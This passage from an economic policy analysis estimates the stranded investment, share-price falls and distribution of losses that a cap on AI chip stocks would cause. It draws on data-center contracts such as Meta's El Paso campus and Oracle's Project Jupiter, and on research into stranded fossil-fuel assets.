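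A cap would probably make owners keep their chips longer. Today an owner often replaces a working chip to get more computing power from the same site. Under a cap measured in H100-equivalents, the newer chip would also use up more of the allowance, so the owner would gain little except lower electricity and repair bills. Many owners would wait until their chips failed before replacing them. If nobody retired any chips for three years, the loss at a cap of 10 million would reach $288 billion. An analyst should therefore assume a longer chip life than companies would choose without a cap.

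Accounting lives also affect how much owners could claim under a cap that forces them to switch chips off. On a three-year schedule, a two-year-old chip still has a third of its purchase price on the books. On a six-year schedule it has two-thirds, so the owner could claim twice as much.

### Buildings and grid connections

A data center's building and grid connection outlast several generations of chips. They also make up a shrinking share of some companies' capital spending. About 75 percent of Microsoft's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 went on short-lived assets such as chips, up from half a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手* (2026). That share matches the S&P rule of three dollars of equipment per dollar of building.

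By that rule, the $45 billion for a million H100-equivalents consists of about $34 billion for equipment and $11 billion for the building. Suppose the government only freezes new installations for two years, after the equipment has arrived. Equipment that lasts five years would lose two-fifths of its value in storage, or $13.5 billion. A building that lasts 25 years would lose about 8 percent, or $0.9 billion. The grid connection may lose no value, and it could gain value where other developers face a wait of several years. Nearly all the loss from a short freeze therefore comes from the chips.

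Under a permanent cap, a company will find it harder to recover its investment in a surplus building than in surplus chips. Owners in the example still buy 2 million new chips a year as replacements, so the company could sell its surplus chips to them. Those buyers will mostly install the chips in place of old ones and won't need another building. Some may want a modern hall with better cooling, since dense new servers give off more heat, but then an older hall will stand empty instead.

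Manzi and colleagues expect few surplus data centers to be converted to other uses, because many are in remote places, which they think limits the buildings' residual value. They also note that after the dot-com boom, vacancy rates reached 50 to 70 percent in places such as Northern Virginia, Dallas and Silicon Valley. Those areas had plenty of potential tenants, unlike the sites of many new AI campuses.

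An analyst should therefore establish how long the cap will last, then estimate salvage separately for chips, buildings and connections. If owners in the example recover a fifth of what they have sunk, they get back $34 billion at a cap of 10 million, which reduces the loss from $171 billion to $137 billion.

### Why share prices would fall much further

News reports about a cap would probably lead with the fall in share prices, which is a much larger number. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, estimated this fall in May 2026 for a two-year pause in AI development. He wanted to protect his own investments and to predict how much political opposition a pause would meet. In his model, the S&P 500 index immediately falls by 27.8 percent, or about $20 trillion.

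| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| Largest cloud companies | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| AI labs | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

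The pause begins in January 2028, when an international agency restricts data centers above a certain power. Spending on AI training drops by 90 percent, and AI capabilities improve at a fifth of their former speed. Computing power becomes cheaper, so people use more of it to run existing models, which partly offsets the drop. When training resumes in 2030, regulation keeps progress at half the speed it would otherwise have.

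The results depend heavily on what investors would have expected without a pause. McCluskey assumes that AI revenue would have grown by 63 percent a year until 2028 and still by 40 percent in 2040, when the whole economy would have been growing by 30 percent a year. He says the 30 percent figure reflects what markets would predict in 2028 more than his own expectations, and he sees room for even faster growth. He also assumes that share prices before the pause were not inflated by a bubble.

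Very little of the $20 trillion fall in McCluskey's model is stranded investment. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have together spent a little over $2 trillion on capital investment in their entire history, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). Even if a pause destroyed every data center, warehouse and office that money bought, the loss would be about a tenth of the modeled fall.

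In the model, the rest of the loss comes mostly from revenue lost after the pause. During the pause, in 2028 and 2029, the AI industry earns about $1.8 trillion less than it would have otherwise, which is only about 0.3 percent of the revenue lost by 2040. The annual gap then keeps widening, because revenue grows more slowly from a lower starting point, and reaches $175 trillion in 2040. Shareholders had paid for this expected revenue, but the data centers that would earn most of it had not yet been built.

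McCluskey's tests of his own assumptions confirm this. A one-year pause lowers the S&P 500 by 27.5 percent and a four-year pause by 29.6 percent, although the longer pause leaves equipment idle for four times as long. The strictness of regulation after the pause has more effect. The index falls by 24.5 percent if regulation is weak and by 30.3 percent if it is aggressive. The fall is 18.9 percent if AI matters less to the economy and depends less on new training runs than he assumes, and 35.9 percent if it matters more and depends more on them.

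McCluskey assumes that some of the immediate fall is an overreaction, caused partly by panic and partly by investors who bought shares with borrowed money and have to sell. More than a third of the lost value returns within a year, including nearly all of the value lost outside AI.

The long-run figures deserve little weight. The model's summary includes an implied loss of $840 trillion in the AI sector's market value, more than eleven times the value of the whole S&P 500 before the pause. A sector can't lose more than it is worth, so at least that output must be wrong, though the 27.8 percent figure doesn't depend on it.

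McCluskey also modeled a pause in development, which would affect some companies differently than a stock cap would. In the example, a cap of 10 million cuts chip sales over three years from 18 million H100-equivalents to 6 million. Chipmakers could therefore do even worse than in his model, while cloud companies with working chips could do better because computing power would be scarce.

### Losses that would have happened anyway

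AI investors lost a great deal of money in autumn 2026 even though there was no cap on AI chips. In June, CoreWeave sold bonds with a yield, or annual return to the buyer, of 9.675 percent. By mid-October, investors were demanding 15 percent to hold them. They worried about how much CoreWeave and similar companies had borrowed while interest rates were rising quickly.

New companies also found it hard to raise money. The Business Times' *Market sell-off, rising rates test AI data centre deal boom* (2026) reports that three listings of data-center businesses stopped within about a week. One was the Australian neocloud Firmus, which wanted a $30 billion valuation when it had built 46 of its planned 912 megawatts. At the end of the month, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost $900 billion of market value in a day after reporting their results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom*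 (2026).

Investor sentiment improved briefly in early November, when CoreWeave reported that its revenue had almost tripled in a year. Its shares rose nearly 20 percent the next day. By November 12 one of its bonds had recovered to 82 percent of face value, according to Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave’s Bonds Signal Cooling Investor Angst On Elevated Debt Load*. But in the week to November 20, the main US index of chip shares fell 17.1 percent, its worst week since September 2001, as UDN's *AI泡沫爆了嗎？* (2026) reported. On November 25 the index was more than 43 percent below its June record, and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 was almost 18 percent.

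That 43 percent is about three-quarters of the fall McCluskey expects for semiconductor shares in a pause. Ehsan (2026) calculates in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* that by the end of November the index had recovered slightly, to 35.5 percent below the record. It was still 33 percent higher than at the start of the year. If governments had announced a cap on December 1, its opponents could have used June prices as the baseline and blamed the cap for the earlier fall, while its supporters could have used January prices and denied that anyone had lost money.

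An analyst can avoid this by comparing prices just before and just after the announcement, but only if the announcement is a surprise. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) attributes part of the November fall to Democratic wins in the US midterm elections, which investors thought would bring tighter rules and a slower, costlier buildout. Those rules concerned American data centers, not an international cap. But if investors had been expecting a cap, the resulting losses would count toward its cost even though they came before it. The proper comparison is with prices in a world where nobody expects a cap.

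Share prices are also a poor measure of the counterfactual loss on physical assets. A data center runs just as well after its owner's shares have halved. Even bankruptcy need not strand it, because lenders can take over the chips and keep renting them out. In November, insuring CoreWeave's debt against default for five years cost about 11.35 percent of the insured sum each year, according to CNA's *CoreWeave beats quarterly revenue estimates as AI demand defies growing doubts*. If lenders would recover 40 percent after a default, as is usually assumed, that price implies a chance of default of about 60 percent within five years. The true chance is lower, because insurers also charge for taking the risk. The insurance price reflects how likely CoreWeave is to miss its payments, and is a much poorer guide to whether customers will rent its chips.

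The sell-off matters more for its effect on planned additions. An analyst quoted in KSL's *Private credit roundup* said lenders had begun to favor data centers close to completion and to demand more for lending to the others. If this led owners in the example to cancel half of the 8 million chips planned for year 3, they would lose the 10 percent already spent on those projects, or $18 billion, even without a cap. A cap of 10 million chips announced afterward would strand $153 billion instead of $171 billion.

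### The dispute over overbuilding

The counterfactual loss could be much larger if the industry is building more than it can ever use. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali 2026) makes this case by comparing investment with revenue. It cites J.P. Morgan analysts who expect $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure over five years and think the industry needs $650 billion of revenue a year to justify it. Bain consultants put the required revenue at $2 trillion. OpenAI earned $13 billion in 2025 and Anthropic $4 billion. Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at a Vanderbilt University research group, expects a crash would leave data centers stranded and wants Congress to turn them into a public cloud.

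Ramzanali's comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets two companies' 2025 revenue against what the whole industry will need years later, after most of the investment has been made. By March 2026, according to his notes, each company was already earning at a rate of about $19 billion a year. The comparison also leaves out what cloud companies earn from AI, which he considers uncertain. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

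Even so, the research firm Gartner sees a risk on a similar scale. It estimates that companies may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending by 2030 if revenue falls short (The Business Times, *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech’s strong earnings*, 2026). The estimate does not include the probability of such a shortfall.

However, nearly everyone who rents out computing power reports a shortage. Google cannot meet demand for its data centers. A banker who advises investors in the sector told The Business Times that there was "not remotely enough data centres built for the demand". Microsoft spent less than planned in the third quarter, but it said this was because neoclouds had delivered capacity late, and it did not report weaker demand. Before the October results, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet had a combined backlog of nearly $1.7 trillion in signed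 sales, according to The Korea Times' *Big Tech earnings to test AI boom amid market turmoil* (2026).

High demand does not guarantee a good return, however. Jim Chanos, an investor who bets on falling shares, calculated after CoreWeave's November results that the company earns 2 to 3 percent a year before tax on the capital it has invested. That is far less than the interest rate it pays on its bonds. He also noted that its revenue per megawatt had fallen from a year earlier. Chanos profits if other investors come to share his doubts, but CoreWeave itself reported a loss of $709 million for a quarter in which it could raise its prices.

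The two sides are partly talking about different years. A shortage in 2026 is good evidence that data centers opening soon will find tenants. It is much weaker evidence about those due in 2029, when several years of construction will have added to supply and some of today's largest customers may have run out of money. Signed contracts reduce the risk only if those customers can pay. The counterfactual loss is therefore probably small for projects that are nearly complete and larger for distant ones, so an analyst should estimate the percentage lost separately for each opening year.

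In the example, the $171 billion stranded at a cap of 10 million consists of $72 billion in year-1 projects, $72 billion in year-2 projects and $27 billion in year-3 projects. If owners would have lost 10, 30 and 50 percent of these amounts without a cap, the counterfactual loss is $42 billion. Subtracting this and the $34 billion of salvage leaves about $95 billion attributable to the cap. An analyst who believes that the industry has badly overbuilt might choose 30, 60 and 90 percent, which leaves about $48 billion. One who expects demand to exceed supply throughout would subtract only the salvage, which leaves $137 billion.

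## Finding who would lose and who would gain

Contracts divide the $95 billion loss in the worked example among tenants, landlords, lenders, utilities and electricity customers, though the whole loss is often mistakenly assigned to "the industry". Some owners of installed chips would earn more under a cap than without one. An analyst can find out who would pay by going through the contracts for one blocked site.

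### A blocked gigawatt in El Paso

Meta is building a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas, which should start to open in 2028. Meta (2026) announced in July that funds managed by BlackRock would own 80 percent of it and Meta would own the rest. The buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment will cost about $14 billion. At the earlier rate of $50 billion per gigawatt, the chips and servers would cost Meta about $36 billion more. BlackRock's share of the $14 billion is $11.2 billion, and the financing includes $12.5 billion of debt, so most of the outside money comes from lenders.

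Meta will lease the whole campus for four years, with options to extend the lease to 20 years. Lichtenberg explains that landlords used to get leases of 10 to 15 years, but that technology companies now want to be able to leave sooner because AI equipment lasts only four to six years. Few lenders would finance a building whose only tenant could leave after four years, so Meta provides a *residual value guarantee*, a promise to make up the shortfall if it leaves within the first 16 years and the campus is worth less than a threshold, which starts at about $13 billion and falls over time.

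Suppose a cap prevents Meta from installing its chips, and it leaves after four years. Without the cap the campus would by then have been worth $13 billion, but now it sells for $4 billion. The guarantee threshold has fallen to $11 billion, and the venture still owes its lenders $11 billion. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the venture itself owes all the debt. The $9 billion loss then falls as follows:

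| Who loses | If the guarantee pays | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| BlackRock's funds | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Lenders | $0 | $7.0 billion |

Meta would also have paid four years' rent for an empty building. This would total about $6.4 billion if the ratio of rent to construction cost is the same as at Meta's Louisiana campus.

The terms of the guarantee determine whether Meta or the lenders would lose $7 billion. Meta owes the payment only "if certain conditions are met", and its announcement does not list the conditions. A government considering a cap should ask to see them, because the lenders would bear the loss if the guarantee excluded buildings made useless by a new law.

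Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that Meta's $28 billion guarantee for the Louisiana campus Hyperion set off a bidding war among lenders for the $26 billion of debt. Meta announced that the buyers included the bond manager PIMCO. In both deals, the guarantee is initially slightly larger than the debt, so it can protect the lenders almost completely but does much less for the other owners. Meta estimates its maximum loss on Hyperion at about $46 billion. It would lose that much only if it paid all the rent and its full share of construction costs, and the campus then turned out to be worthless.

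The loser is easier to identify under an ordinary long lease. In July 2026 Meta signed about $68 billion of data-center leases lasting 18 to 20 years, according to BTW Media. If a cap left those buildings empty, Meta would owe the rent for the whole term unless it found another tenant.

### Contracts when a law blocks the chips

A cap would make it illegal to install new chips, but renting a building and buying electricity would still be legal. This affects how two common contract clauses would apply. A *change-in-law clause* sets out who bears the cost if a new law makes a contract more expensive or impossible to carry out. A *force majeure clause* excuses a party if an event beyond its control, which often includes government action, prevents it from doing what it promised. Many force majeure clauses excuse a failure to deliver but not a failure to pay.

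A cloud company that could not install its chips would therefore probably owe its customer no damages, and the customer would not have to pay for computing power it never received. But the cloud company would still owe its landlord rent and its utility the minimum payment. It could argue that the lease had lost its whole purpose, but American courts rarely release a tenant on that ground. The wording of each contract matters, and most of these contracts are private.

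A force majeure notice may achieve little, as Oracle's dispute over Project Jupiter in New Mexico shows. Oracle sent the notice in September 2026 to the developer, a unit of the investment firm Blue Owl, because the site might not get power in time to open in 2028. BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data centre project over power delays* (2026) quotes a source who says that Oracle is responsible for getting the power and cannot end the lease under any circumstances. The notice would only extend the period in which Oracle pays a lower rent. Blue Owl would still collect the full rent for as many years as planned, but starting later.

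These terms come from one unnamed person. KSL's *Oracle cites 'force majeure' to shield itself on data center* relays an earlier Bloomberg report that left open whether the notice could free Oracle from its obligations. Oracle said it was not leaving the project, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*.

If the source is right, Oracle bears most of the cost of a delay. Blue Owl has about $3 billion of its own money in the project and earns 9 percent a year on it during development, rising to about 11 percent once the site is complete, so a year's delay postpones about $60 million of its income. Oracle has to pay the cost of the project's $18 billion bank loan, which at 7 percent interest would be about $1.3 billion a year once the project has drawn the full amount.

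The sunk cost has also kept growing. In November the company building the site's power plant gave up its right to a prompt decision on an air permit because it feared a refusal. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay* explains that work on the data center's buildings has continued because they do not need that permit. If governments were negotiating a cap, builders could likewise keep spending until it took effect.

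Some customers can leave if a site is late, as Anthropic can with Nscale. A neocloud could therefore permanently lose a customer because of a two-year freeze, unless its contract extends the deadline when government action causes the delay. It would still owe the same debts after the customer left. Project Jupiter has a similar chain of contracts, since Oracle is building the site to supply OpenAI.

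Customers sometimes promise to buy capacity that nobody else wants. According to a note in Meta's accounts, *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), the company may have to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, but less if the provider can sell it to others. If a cap made computing power scarce, the provider would easily find other buyers for its running chips and Meta would owe little, whereas in a glut Meta could owe the full amount.

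### Who pays for unused power

A utility has to build lines and substations before a data center opens. To protect other customers, many utilities require large users to pay a minimum even if they use little power. Ohio's regulator approved such a tariff for AEP Ohio in July 2025. New data centers above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they signed up for, for up to 12 years, including up to four years to reach full use. Owners must also show that they can afford the payments, and they owe an exit fee if they cancel.

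Under this tariff, a one-gigawatt site with no chips would pay as if it were using 850 megawatts. These minimum payments last 12 years, but the lines last much longer. Suppose a utility spends $600 million on lines and plans to recover $15 million a year for 40 years. Ignoring interest and the build-up period, the data center's minimum payments recover $153 million (85 percent of $15 million, for 12 years). If no other customer needs the lines, $447 million is left unrecovered. For a utility with 1.5 million customers, that is about $300 each, or $11 a year for the remaining 28 years.

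If the data center's owner goes bankrupt in the third year, the utility can keep any collateral and claim the rest of what it is owed alongside the other creditors. The regulator then decides whether the utility's shareholders or its other customers pay for whatever it doesn't recover. A cap could bankrupt several neoclouds in the same region at once, so a utility can't count on another data center taking over the lines.

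Electricity customers could also gain from a cap, because data centers that never open do not add to demand for power. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Myers West told a US Senate committee that wholesale prices near data centers had risen by as much as 267 percent in five years. She co-directs the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, and her figure describes the worst-affected places. Even so, a household might save more from lower power prices than it paid toward the unused lines.

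Project Jupiter plans to generate much of its own electricity with fuel cells, partly on gas from a new pipeline. This protects other electricity customers, but Oracle, the power developer and the pipeline company would have to divide the loss. Meta's agreements to buy renewable energy last from three to 25 years and contain no fixed or minimum volume. Meta may still have to take whatever a wind or solar farm produces, so the lack of a minimum doesn't prove that it could stop buying.

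### How a cap can make chip owners richer

How much a cap raises the price of renting a chip depends on the *elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which customers cut their use when the price goes up by 1 percent. A 10 percent price increase reduces use by about 5 percent if the elasticity is 0.5, and by nearly 20 percent if it is 2.

Let Q be the stock of chips and ε the elasticity. If the elasticity is the same at every price and all chips are in use, then

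rent per chip = k × Q<sup>−1/ε</sup>

total rental income = k × Q<sup>1 − 1/ε</sup>

where k is a constant that reflects how strong demand is. Suppose the cap holds the stock at 12 million H100-equivalents when it would otherwise have reached 16 million, as in year 2 of the worked example. Q is then three-quarters of what it would have been. With an elasticity of 0.5, total income is multiplied by 0.75<sup>−1</sup>, or 1.33. With an elasticity of 2, it is multiplied by 0.75<sup>0.5</sup>, or 0.87.

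| Elasticity | Rent per chip | Total rental income | Share of its planned chips a firm needs to earn as much as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +78% | +33% | 56% |
| 1 | +33% | no change | 75% |
| 2 | +15% | −13% | 87% |

The rent per chip rises in every row, so a company that already has all the chips it wanted gains even if total income falls. A company still waiting for most of its chips loses, even if total income rises. The last column shows the break-even point. With an elasticity of 0.5, a company that planned to have 100,000 chips would earn as much from 56,000 at the higher rent as it would have earned from all 100,000 without the cap.

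Owners also save money on the chips they don't buy. The 4 million blocked chips would have cost $180 billion, and owners could still avoid $108 billion of that. So even with an elasticity of 2, their profits could rise while their income falls.

The elasticity is uncertain but probably low at first, because companies that have built products on AI can't quickly do without it. CoreWeave's price increases in 2026 are consistent with a low elasticity, but growing demand could equally explain them. Over several years, customers can switch to smaller models or write more efficient software, so the elasticity should rise and the extra income should shrink.

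The cap must also leave demand for chips intact. If the same agreement banned large training runs, AI labs would need fewer chips and rents could fall, as they do in McCluskey's model of a pause.

Long contracts can pass the scarcity rent to the customer. Suppose an AI lab has agreed to pay $2 an hour for a running chip, and a cap raises the market price by 78 percent, to $3.56. The lab keeps the $1.56 difference until its contract ends, when the cloud company can charge more.

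### Exposure and ability to absorb it

| Group | Main loss | Possible gain | Ability to absorb the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Lost sales and parts already on order | Very little | High for Nvidia, lower for small suppliers |
| Large cloud companies | Leases, guarantees and chips on order | Higher rents on installed chips | High |
| Neoclouds | Unfinished sites with fixed debts | Higher rents on finished sites | Low |
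| AI labs | Slower growth and more expensive computing power | Fixed-price contracts for running chips | Low |
| Private lenders and insurers | Loans on sites that never open | Safer loans on sites already running | Moderate, if they have spread their loans |
| Utilities | Lines and power plants without a customer | Capacity for other customers | High if regulators let them raise bills |
| Local governments | Construction jobs and expected taxes | Less strain on power and water | Low where one site dominates |
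| Ordinary shareholders | Lower share prices | Shares in the companies that gain | Varies widely |

Chipmakers would gain almost nothing from a cap, because it would make permission to run chips scarce while chips themselves stayed plentiful. In the worked example, a cap of 12 million H100-equivalents cuts chip purchases over three years from 18 million to 8 million. Nvidia could survive that on its current margins, but it would have to pay for parts it no longer needed and could be liable for rent it has guaranteed for other companies.

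AI labs have promised to spend far more than they earn. OpenAI has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle, $250 billion from Microsoft, $38 billion from Amazon and $22 billion from CoreWeave, according to Myers West. She warns that if OpenAI cannot pay, the losses will spread through these companies, which also have deals with one another. A cap could release OpenAI from the part of those contracts that its suppliers cannot deliver. That would reduce the danger to OpenAI but leave the suppliers with the data centers.

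Some of the lenders' money belongs to ordinary savers, because private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, draw on pensions, life insurance and retirement accounts. Myers West points out that the state pension plans of New York and Pennsylvania are invested in a Blue Owl fund that helped finance Hyperion. If Meta's guarantee holds, those plans face less risk than she implies. A pension fund that had lent to a neocloud without a guarantor would be much more exposed.

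About 60 percent of Americans own shares, and seven technology companies make up about a third of the US market. Myers West cites an estimate that a $1 trillion fall in share prices would reduce consumer spending by about $35 billion. At that ratio, the $20 trillion fall in McCluskey's model would reduce spending by about $700 billion. The ratio may not hold for so large a fall, and foreign investors own some of the shares. But a cap could still hurt businesses unconnected to data centers, such as shops and restaurants.

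Local governments would lose most from a cap imposed during construction. More than 2,300 people already work on the El Paso site, and the number should peak above 4,000, but the finished campus will employ only 300. The city would therefore lose many more jobs from a cap imposed now than from one imposed after the campus opened.

### Which companies could accept today's stock

If governments froze the example's stock at today's 10 million chips, it would not grow to 16 million in year 2. The rent per chip that year would be about 2.6 times as high as without the cap if the elasticity is 0.5, and about 1.3 times as high if it is 2. A company would earn at least as much as planned if its installed chips were at least 39 percent of the number it planned to have in year 2 in the first case, or 79 percent in the second.

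Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the most likely to accept such a cap, because they already run large fleets of chips and have other profitable businesses that can cover the cost of empty buildings. Their shareholders might still object, since they paid for growth that the cap would prevent. Meta is less likely to support a cap. It uses most of its chips itself, so it would collect little of the higher rent. Its commitments on leases that had not yet begun also grew from $183 billion to $279 billion between March and June 2026, according to BTW Media.

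A cap at today's stock of AI chips would deprive Nvidia of most of its growth, and a neocloud that is still building might not survive it. Only about a twentieth of Nscale's planned chips are running, so rents would have to rise about twentyfold for those chips to earn what Nscale had expected from the whole fleet. A neocloud with finished sites and few chips on order would be much better off, and might even support the cap.

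### The same ceiling in two countries

Suppose the country in the worked example, country A, has a rival, country B, which has 4 million H100-equivalents and plans to reach 5 million in year 1, 6 million in year 2 and 8 million in year 3. Both countries have the same cost per chip and the same sunk shares. If they agree on a ceiling of 12 million each, A strands $99 billion before salvage and B strands nothing, because B did not plan to reach 12 million. If each freezes its stock at today's level instead, A strands $171 billion and B $63 billion. The freeze spreads the losses more evenly but makes A's lead permanent, so B may prefer the common ceiling even though A objects to it.

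The losses can also cross borders. A foreign pension fund may own part of a stranded American site, and an American chipmaker may lose sales in countries where no data centers are stranded. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory those chips need. A cap that didn't affect their own data centers could still cost both countries heavily through lost exports and underused factories.

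## Judging the losers' power to resist, from climate policy

An owner who would lose money under a cap has a reason to oppose it but may not have the power to stop it. Whoever sets the cap has to judge which losers could block or weaken it. No government has yet tried a cap on AI chips, so the longest record of such resistance comes from climate policy, where owners of coal plants and oil fields have faced a similar threat since the 1990s.

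### Why existing assets are hard to abandon

Unruh's *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000) explains why economies keep burning fossil fuels even when cleaner technologies exist. In his account, a technology gets an early lead, its makers learn to produce it more cheaply, and other businesses build around it. Cars needed roads, filling stations and mechanics, and each made owning a car more useful. Then institutions form whose work depends on the technology, such as unions, trade associations and government agencies. In electricity, regulators guaranteed utilities a return on what they built, so the utilities built more. By the time people notice the harm, a cleaner technology has to compete with the whole system, including its laws.

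Unruh illustrated this argument with history and did not test it on data, so it can't be used to predict how long a particular industry will resist change. Similar ties have begun to form around AI chips. Utilities are building lines for data centers, pension funds hold some of the debt, and programmers write much of their software specifically for Nvidia's chips. But most of these ties are only a few years old, whereas the electricity system formed over about a century.

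In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, Colgan, Green and Hale (2021) divide assets into those that speed up climate change, such as oil fields, and those that climate change damages, such as coastal homes and fisheries. Owners of both kinds could lose what they have, so each group tries to protect its own assets at the other's expense.

Colgan and colleagues assume that owners of more valuable assets have more political power, partly because they lobby and partly because politicians are reluctant to harm an important industry even if nobody lobbies them. A carbon limit lowers the value of coal mines, which leaves their owners with less influence over the next limit. If the mine owners block the limit, their mines keep their value, while climate change lowers the value of coastal property and so weakens its owners. An early victory for either group therefore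 makes its later victories easier.

Colgan and colleagues call the fight *existential politics* when a policy could eliminate something of central importance to its owner. The Polish city of Bełchatów has 60,000 residents, and the company that runs its coal mine and power plants employs 8,000 people. The city would lose most of its income if it lost coal. An investment fund, by contrast, can sell its oil shares and buy something else.

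Their evidence consists of examples. The five largest private oil companies spend more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying. On the other side, investors holding $22 trillion wrote to the G20 governments in 2017 to demand continued support for the Paris climate agreement. These examples show that both groups organize, but not how much either changed policy.

A neocloud with one unfinished site is in much the same position as Bełchatów, while Amazon is closer to the investment fund. The people who favor limits are in a weaker position on AI than on climate. The owner of a beach house knows which asset climate change threatens, but most people who fear superintelligence have no particular asset to defend, so they are harder to organize.

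A chip cap has one political advantage over a carbon limit, because it would immediately benefit the owners of installed chips, who include some of the world's largest companies. In *Existential Politics*, Green adds the owners of green assets to the theory and finds that they are fewer and politically weaker than the owners of fossil assets. She proposes using international tax, finance and trade institutions to create more green asset owners.

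### How long existing plants commit a country

*Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much carbon dioxide the world's power plants, factories, vehicles and buildings would still emit if owners used them for as long and as heavily as in the past. It assumed that power plants and industrial boilers last 40 years and ordinary cars last 15. Equipment that existed in 2018 would emit 658 billion tonnes, and power plants then proposed or under construction would add 188 billion. The total of 846 billion was well above the 580 billion that the world could still emit for a 50 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees, or the 420 billion for a 66 percent chance.

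"Committed" has a looser meaning here than in an inventory of AI capacity. A coal plant's owner has signed no contract to emit and can close the plant early. Estimated committed emissions from existing equipment range from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes, depending on how long and how heavily owners use the equipment. A count of plants therefore measures what a government would have to overturn, but doesn't predict whether the government will do so.

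The average coal plant was 39.6 years old in the United States but only 11.1 in China. If plants last 40 years, the American ones were nearly worn out, while the Chinese ones had 72 percent of their lives left. AI chips look more like the Chinese plants. If the stock has doubled every year and chips last five years, the average chip is about 1.3 years old and has 74 percent of its life left. But that is less than four years, compared with almost 29 for the Chinese plants. A government that can't overcome resistance from chip owners could wait for their chips to wear out, provided it can stop the owners from buying more.

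Tong and colleagues also looked for plants that a government could close cheaply. Power and industry accounted for more than three-quarters of the committed emissions but less than a quarter of the equipment's value, about $5 trillion of $22 trillion. Closing those plants early would avoid a lot of emissions for each dollar lost. The equivalent among chips would be those in their last year of use, whose book value is at most a fifth of their purchase price. But few chips in a fast-growing stock are that old, so switching them off would barely reduce the total.

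### Who finally owns the losses

The most detailed attempt to trace stranded assets to their owners concerns oil and gas. In *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies*, Semieniuk, Holden and colleagues (2022) modeled investors who had expected policies leading to 3.5 degrees of warming. In 2022, these investors realize that the European Union and East Asia will meet their net-zero pledges, which would keep warming to about 2 degrees. The researchers calculated that 43,439 oil and gas sites would lose $1.4 trillion in profit over 15 years, discounted at 6 percent a year. They then traced the losses through a network of 1.8 million companies to governments and individuals.

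Because the $1.4 trillion is lost profit, it can't be compared with the $95 billion in the worked example, which counts only money already spent. The ownership pattern is more useful, because a negotiator who looked only at where the assets were would miss much of the opposition. Sites in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accounted for 39 percent of the losses, but owners in those countries bore about 55 percent. The United Kingdom's loss was nine times as large when counted by where companies had their headquarters as when counted by where the oil and gas fields were.

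In the United States, the richest 10 percent of households would bear about 82 percent of the losses. Semieniuk and colleagues suggest that these households might use their influence to lobby for bailouts, but they didn't study any lobbying. The loss would be only 0.4 percent of these households' wealth, so many of them might hardly notice it. The companies at greatest risk have a much stronger motive, since 239 of them would lose more than their entire equity. Shareholders in large technology companies could similarly lose more money in total than the neoclouds but resist a cap less.

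The losses would also extend beyond owners. Oil and gas companies would lose about four times as much revenue as profit, and much of that revenue pays workers and suppliers. Governments would directly bear 34 percent of the lost profit, mostly outside the OECD. Some governments negotiating over chips would also be investors, through sovereign wealth funds and state companies.

### How building more can defeat a policy

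Companies decide what to build partly by guessing what the government will do. Kalkuhl, Steckel and Edenhofer (2020), in *All or nothing*, put this into a theoretical model of the energy sector and got an extreme result. The carbon tax ends up either at zero or so high that nobody invests in fossil energy. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The government announces a carbon tax, and companies decide how many fossil-fuel plants to build.
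2. Once the plants exist, their cost is sunk. The tax can't prevent that investment any more, but it still takes income from the owners.
3. A government that listens to the owners now wants a lower tax than it announced. One that needs revenue may also want to change the rate.
4. Companies foresee this, so they ignore the announcement and build for the tax they really expect. If they expect a low one, they build many plants, and the government has more owners to protect. If they expect a high one, they build few, and the government has little reason to retreat.
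5. A moderate tax doesn't last, because it leads companies to build plants that the government will then want to protect. Only the two extremes remain.

Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*, which means that a government no longer wants to carry out its plan once others have acted on it. In both of the model's outcomes, companies guess the tax correctly, so no plant is stranded, but the threat of stranding still determines the policy.

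A simplified version for chips shows how expectations can be self-fulfilling. Suppose the government in the worked example thinks a cap of 10 million chips is worth $150 billion to the country. Because owners lobby, it counts each dollar they lose as $1.50, so it will impose the cap only if they lose less than $100 billion. If companies expect the government to give in, they keep building and stand to lose $171 billion, so it drops the cap. If they expect it to hold firm, they stop early and stand to lose $60 billion, so it imposes the cap. No company is large enough to change the outcome alone, and none has to overbuild on purpose.

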